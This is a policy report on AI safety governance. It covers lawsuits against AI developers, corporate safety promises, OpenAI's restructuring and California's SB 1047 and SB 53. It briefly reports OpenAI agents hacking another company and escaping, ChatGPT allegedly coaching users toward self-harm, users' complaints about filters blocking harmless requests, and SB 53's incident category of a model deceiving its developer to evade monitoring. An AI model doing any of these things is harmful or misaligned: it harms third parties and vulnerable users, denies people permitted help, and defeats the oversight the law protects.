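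By late 2026, states were using harm to young users as grounds for much broader demands. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT for children, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values. No court had granted either request when Hindustan Times reported on them in November. But a state that can show a child was injured has grounds to sue that someone worried about a future catastrophe usually lacks.

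### Subscribers against an agreed slowdown

In September 2026, paying customers went to court over the speed of AI development. Amodei had published an essay on 12 September calling for the whole industry to slow down together, and the leaders of rival developers publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all the other subscribers in the country.

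*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains the legal theory of *Buist v. Anthropic*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, typically by raising prices. Here the monthly price stayed the same, but the plaintiffs say they were also paying for steady improvements. If developers agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers get less for the same money, which the plaintiffs call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth only $18. Each subscriber would have lost $2 a month and could claim $6, because antitrust law triples damages. The plaintiffs also want an order ending the alleged agreement.

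The plaintiffs face obvious difficulties. They concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued. They must also prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. As further evidence of an agreement, they cite a joint statement by senior staff in July and a working group of company representatives that they say had been meeting since then.

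A good motive may not save the developers, however, if the plaintiffs prove an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not decide otherwise for themselves. The *Buist* plaintiffs similarly argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

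The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which collective restraint replaces each company's own responsibility. They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

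This position is coherent, but it would leave a cautious developer to either slow down alone and risk losing customers to faster rivals, or wait for the government. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said the companies did not need to wait for one, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, developers would need the state's permission to slow down together, which is the form of slowdown that would hurt each of them least.

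The court has not yet ruled on the theory itself. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). At the start of October the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent anyone else. In another case, a California judge dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who said that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by tying it to Microsoft's cloud (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). That claim rested on different facts, so its dismissal is weak evidence of how *Buist* will end.

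Four plaintiffs are also poor evidence of what subscribers want, since most people who use AI every day told pollsters they wanted more regulation. In November, while the four companies were still defending the suit that accused them of slowing down together, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued them and Meta. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* reported that the non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

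### Who bears the risk

Customers judge a product by what they notice while using it, such as its warmth, speed, mistakes and refusals. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025 and found that the most common frustrations were false answers and content filtering. Grok attracted users through its looser content policy. The respondents came mostly from technology forums, so they don't represent the public. Testing for dangerous abilities was not among the nine reasons for choosing a chatbot that the survey offered, so the results can't show that users don't care about it. The complaints about filtering do show one way a safety measure can annoy customers, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests will sometimes block harmless ones.

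Another problem is that most of the people threatened by catastrophic risk are neither buying nor selling the product, which would be true even if customers were perfectly informed. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. When OpenAI's agents hacked another company in the summer of 2026, the damage fell on that company, and a ChatGPT subscriber would have noticed nothing.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an extra safety measure would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. It would be worth $100 million to the world, or 1.25 cents to each of eight billion people. A developer with a billion users could collect at most their share, $12.5 million, so it would lose money if the measure cost more than that. In practice it would collect much less, because of the same collective-action problem that weakens boycotts. A user who switches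 to a careless rival would still be protected, so she has no selfish reason to pay even her 1.25 cents.

Harm to young users is different because the victim is usually the customer, or the customer's child. Parents can learn what happened, warn others and sue. This helps explain why developers responded within weeks, and why their response is weak evidence that they would do the same about a risk to strangers.

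### What business customers pay for

The argument is too pessimistic about businesses, which often lose money when a model fails. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. A company that can be held liable for its chatbot's mistakes has a good reason to pay more for a reliable model.

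Business customers have also changed what developers sell. In 2023, Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT after engineers pasted confidential source code into it, and several large banks restricted it too. That August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which promised not to train on customers' business data and offered stronger security controls. OpenAI did this because large companies would not otherwise buy the product, though no law had required it.

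Anthropic, which advertises its caution, has done particularly well with businesses. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 150 technical leaders, which found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in market share among businesses. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic's models were also very good at writing code, so the survey does not show that buyers were paying for caution. Most organisations in the survey used several models at once, which makes it easier for a business to move its work elsewhere after a security failure and gives its complaints more force than those of a single subscriber.

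Business demand probably improves some aspects of frontier safety. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems wants the agent to stay within its permissions, and the techniques that achieve this may also make a more powerful model easier to control. The bank has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen. It also has little influence over models that a developer is still testing, such as those behind OpenAI's escaped agents.

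## Holding companies to their promises: Google's safety reports and OpenAI's nonprofit control

Outsiders can rarely see how a developer tests its unreleased models, but they can read what it has promised. When a company has already agreed to a safety measure, campaigners only have to show that it hasn't done what it said, rather than persuade it that the measure is sensible. Two campaigns in 2025 took this approach. One concerned Google's promise to be open about its safety tests, which nobody had the authority to enforce. The other concerned OpenAI's founding purpose as a charity, which two state attorneys general could go to court to uphold.

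### Google's missing safety report

Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK government announced. The companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and not to develop or deploy it at all if they couldn't keep the risks below limits they would set themselves. They also promised to be open about how they did this and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played.

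Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model and its safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full production. But TIME reported that Google had made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier.

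Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, after people had been using the model for almost five weeks, Google added a 17-page document with test results. These showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), a longer report followed in late June.

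It is debatable whether Google broke the Seoul commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, sets no deadline for publishing test results and does not define deployment. It also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. Critics had a stronger case about outside testers, because Google had promised to explain their role and then wouldn't say who they were. Critics could also cite Google's July 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to Fortune (2025), this promise almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

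PauseAI took up the case with what it called its biggest protest yet, outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its volunteers also emailed their members of Parliament, and on 29 August it published an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Press reports counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including a former defence secretary. Only 14 of the 63 sat in the House of Commons, while 22 sat in the House of Lords and 27 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

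They demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models, and state for each release which government agencies and outside organisations tested the model and when.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told TIME that the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and three private organisations: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This disclosure partly met the third demand, though only for one model, and was the campaign's only clear gain. It also gave the critics new grounds for criticism, because Google said the institute had received the model only after its release. Google's reply did not meet the other two demands.

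Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card the day it released the model in November 2025. But California had by then passed a law that would soon require such reports, so the campaign is only one possible explanation for the improvement.

The British government could have strengthened the parliamentarians' position by turning the promises into law. Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests, and he became technology secretary after the election. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to move closer to the Trump administration's position. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation.

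### The hunger strikes of September 2025

A few days after the letter, protesters began asking the same two industry leaders for much more than the letter had. On 2 September Guido Reichstadter, an American activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He demanded that the company stop its race to build more powerful AI and asked to meet Amodei. Three days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him.

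Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major developers agreed to stop too. Google would have had to give up almost nothing at the time to make this promise, and it wouldn't have risked falling behind, because the promise would take effect only if its rivals stopped as well. Reichstadter, by contrast, asked Anthropic to give up its main business whatever its rivals did.

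Trazzi ended his strike after about a week because of his health, Sheremet after a little over two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company made the promise the protesters wanted, and DeepMind responded only with a general statement about the importance of safety. The strikes brought press coverage but did not threaten either company's revenue or legal position.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. That is close to what Trazzi had demanded. But Hassabis had long favoured international cooperation on the last steps towards human-level AI, so he might well have given the same answer without the strike. His answer also does not commit Google to anything.

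### How well companies kept their White House promises

Other developers also fell short on safety reports. By late August 2025, xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool and declined to write one for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. PauseAI concentrated on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

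The most systematic evidence on such promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored 16 companies on eight commitments, which 15 of them had made in 2023 and Apple in 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

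The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of them, including Meta, scored zero. They did next worst, averaging 34%, on rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

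All 16 companies received the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company wants customers to know what its product is good at. It has less commercial reason to describe its defences against theft.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company could score poorly even if it protected its model weights well but kept the details private, which can be sensible for security. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to make information public. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The six highest-scoring companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, and might have taken the same steps anyway. Nor does a good record guarantee that a company will keep its promises later. Google scored 77%, but less than three months after the researchers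 stopped collecting evidence, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

### Why two attorneys general had power over OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, but it limited the profits they could make and left the nonprofit's board in control.

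In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for abandoning its purpose, so American states give their attorneys general the power to do so. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in his state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Either could have asked a court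 to block OpenAI's plan.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after the first news of the plan, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The two main public campaigns came six months later, so they can't have prompted the review.

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of Californian charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charitable nature of OpenAI's assets. It was mainly concerned that wealth built up in a charity's name would go to private investors. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

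A second group, Not For Private Gain, was more concerned with who would control AGI. More than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed its open letter (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signatories asked both attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how the plan would serve its charitable purpose, and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit kept control (Not For Private Gain, 2025). They argued that no sum of money could serve that purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. They also warned that the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public if the nonprofit lost control of the business.

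### What OpenAI changed

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Jennings's office says the change came after its "engagement and prompting".

The attorneys general were probably the main reason OpenAI made concessions. OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. The attorneys general could therefore threaten OpenAI with a serious loss by delaying, without having to win in court. The campaigners helped by supplying legal arguments, testimony from former insiders and evidence that the public cared. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also suing to stop the restructuring, which gave OpenAI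 another reason to make concessions.

Campaigners did not treat the announcement as a victory. In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) called it a possible "step in the right direction" and asked for details. The attorneys general negotiated for nearly six more months. At the end of October they agreed not to object, and in return OpenAI accepted a set of written terms, several of which concern safety directly:

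- On safety and security issues, the directors of the new company may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
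- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The California Attorney General (2025) also obtained regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The San Francisco Superior Court would settle any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The first term, which commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, serves the state's own interests and has little to do with safety.

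### What the critics say was lost

The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter, compares the result with both the original plan and the old structure. It calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

| Safeguard | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
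|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes | No | Only through its power over directors and safety decisions |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' limits | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

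The critics most regretted the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not include AGI, so OpenAI could have decided not to sell AGI at all if that was best for humanity. Microsoft's rights now include AGI. The rule that the mission comes first also doesn't explicitly apply to other matters where profit and the mission may conflict, such as OpenAI's lobbying against regulation.

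They had practical worries too. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves. Within a year, a second director must serve only on the nonprofit's board, but that still leaves a large overlap. The document detailing the safety committee's powers is not public. The nonprofit gets its extra shares only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer speed over caution.

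Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It came closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, but employees and investors forced the board to take him back within days. The nonprofit had more formal power then than it has now, so Weissman has good reason to doubt that it would stop a profitable release. Musk's lawyer attacked the attorneys general on different grounds, saying they could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct through a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

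Even so, the campaign against OpenAI's plan achieved much more than the one against Google. Google could answer its critics with a press statement and keep releasing models, while OpenAI could not safely complete its restructuring if the attorneys general objected. The terms OpenAI accepted also concern the central danger, since they let a committee stop a release. The committee doesn't have to use this power in any particular case, and the public can't sue if it never does, but the attorneys general can go to court if the directors neglect the mission.

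Campaigners will find it hard to repeat this elsewhere. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because its founders had chosen to make it a charity. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls. An attorney general can still use consumer-protection law against any of them, but that law does not require them to put a public purpose ahead of profit.

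### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Google argued that it had kept its promise, but a company can also openly withdraw one. In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of danger and the safeguards required before Anthropic trained or released a model at each level. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more powerful before the safeguards were ready.

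The promise did influence what Anthropic built. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with little training to make biological weapons. These included better defences against the theft of the model's weights, the area where companies did worst in Wang and colleagues' study. But Anthropic was able to release the model with these protections, so it did not have to choose between breaking its promise and delaying the release for a long time.

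On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

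Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while its competitors continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable governments, were probably beyond any company acting alone. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to make similar rules for everyone, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead.

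The argument about competition is serious, but Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Under the new version, Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and a company in a close race can easily find grounds to say that it doesn't.

No authority had to approve the change. Consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, but a company that announces a new policy is hard to accuse of deception. OpenAI can't drop its agreement with California this way, because it would need the attorney general's written consent.

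Customers did not punish Anthropic either. Claude rose to the top of the App Store four days after the new policy took effect. Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon was front-page news that week and easy to understand. Far fewer people had heard of its promise to pause, and most of those who switched to Claude probably didn't know Anthropic had just withdrawn it.

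## From California's vetoed bill to state laws on frontier AI

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required it to keep it. California's legislature had tried to impose such duties in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take precautions with their most powerful models and made them liable if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a much milder bill by the same senator, which became a model for New York and Illinois.

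### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No model then on sale had reached that size, as far as outsiders could tell. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the model, and the ability to shut the whole system down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill.

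Before releasing a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harms". *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction among these harms. The bill would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling them. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

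The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model killed or injured people, damaged property or put public safety in imminent danger. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for a repeat offence. For a hypothetical model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for the first offence and $60 million for a repeat. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to change what it was doing.

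### Who supported it and who opposed it

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Anthropic at first asked for changes, mainly to stop the state from punishing a developer before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of these changes in August, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

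*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some critics objected in particular to the shutdown duty, which they said was technically infeasible and would obstruct open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, since a developer that publishes a model can't switch off other people's copies. Wiener had by then limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

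### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give people a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also said that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, and that rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

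Newsom's objection about size does not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with large revenues. He had found the vetoed bill too narrow, but then signed one that required less of the same companies. He may have thought the evidence too thin to justify strict duties, or he may have given in to industry lobbying. We can't tell which from his message, because a governor who had given in to lobbyists would be unlikely to say so.

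### How SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would decide how to manage risks and would disclose what they did, and others would check their claims.

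Wiener wrote much of this advice into SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill together with the Secure AI Project, and unions, child-safety groups and Anthropic supported it. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it at first but later gave way, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*. Developers could also rely on trade associations to argue for them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, joined the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet in opposing the bill unless legislators changed it. They said a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error was excessive, and asked for 60 days for companies to correct violations.

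Legislators narrowed the bill to meet such objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a dozen changes. The most important ones removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which excluded many outside testers of AI models. Legislators also redefined some reportable incidents so that they counted only if somebody was harmed.

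During these negotiations, in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. OpenAI had issued it in its litigation with Musk and said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's challenge to the company's restructuring. When Calvin made the subpoena public in October, he said it also asked for his private communications about SB 53. OpenAI sent subpoenas to several other critics of the restructuring, including The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that this "doesn't seem great".

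The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. But they showed that an organisation that sponsors a bill is easy to find and may have to pay lawyers to protect its correspondence. Boycotters mostly avoid this risk because cancelling a subscription is anonymous.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

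The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model acting in certain ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

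Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must explain in the framework what it counts as a dangerous ability, how it tests for one and what it does in response, but it chooses the limits itself. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outsiders took part in them. For models it uses only internally, it sends confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

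Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury;
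- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks from retaliation if they report dangers or violations to the attorney general. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

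| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Developer must publish and follow its own |
| Release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Forbidden | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
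| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on these risks |
| State board with power to make rules | Yes | Dropped; a state department advises the legislature |
| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Plan for a public computing cluster for researchers | Yes | Yes |

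### What was already normal practice

Most of SB 53 required the leading developers to do what they already did. In its letter of support, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also had safety frameworks, and a developer can use the model card it would have written anyway to meet the requirement to publish a report on each model.

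The law matters more when a developer is tempted to fall short, as Google was with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party, and the report is due by then, even if the company calls the release experimental. The British parliamentarians can't take credit for the law, since the bill was already moving through the legislature when they wrote to Google. But it gave the public much of what their letter had failed to win. A false statement about catastrophic risk can now also lead to a fine, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

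SB 53 does not prevent a developer from lowering its own standards. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The following February, it dropped the policy's promise to pause without having to change the framework, which the state can enforce. Even if the promise had been in the framework, Anthropic would only have had to publish the change and its reasons. Because the law holds companies to their compliance frameworks, it also gives them a reason to promise less in them.

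### New York, Illinois and the missing auditors

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed Assemblymember Alex Bores's RAISE Act, which was much stricter than SB 53 in places. It required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which had been one of the central rules of SB 1047.

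MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had predicted that California's SB 53 would give New York Governor Kathy Hochul political cover to sign the RAISE Act, and that she might bring the two laws closer together. In December 2025 she signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's text more closely. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the office makes a difference.

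Illinois also followed California's model, but its SB 315 adds annual audits, a safeguard that Newsom had vetoed and that California's legislators had removed twelve months later. Audits address the main weakness of a transparency law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

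Audits are only useful if the auditors are competent and independent of the company that pays them. California took up this problem in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. In their original drafts, SB 813 had the state approve private bodies to verify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 set up a public register of AI auditors with rules against conflicts of interest. Building up a supply of auditors is a slower way to get audits than requiring them, but a requirement would mean little if developers could hire the most lenient auditor. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Newsom also ordered research that autumn into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a requirement to build something similar.

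### The first complaint under SB 53

The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its safety report, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity ability. The company had no definite evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out.

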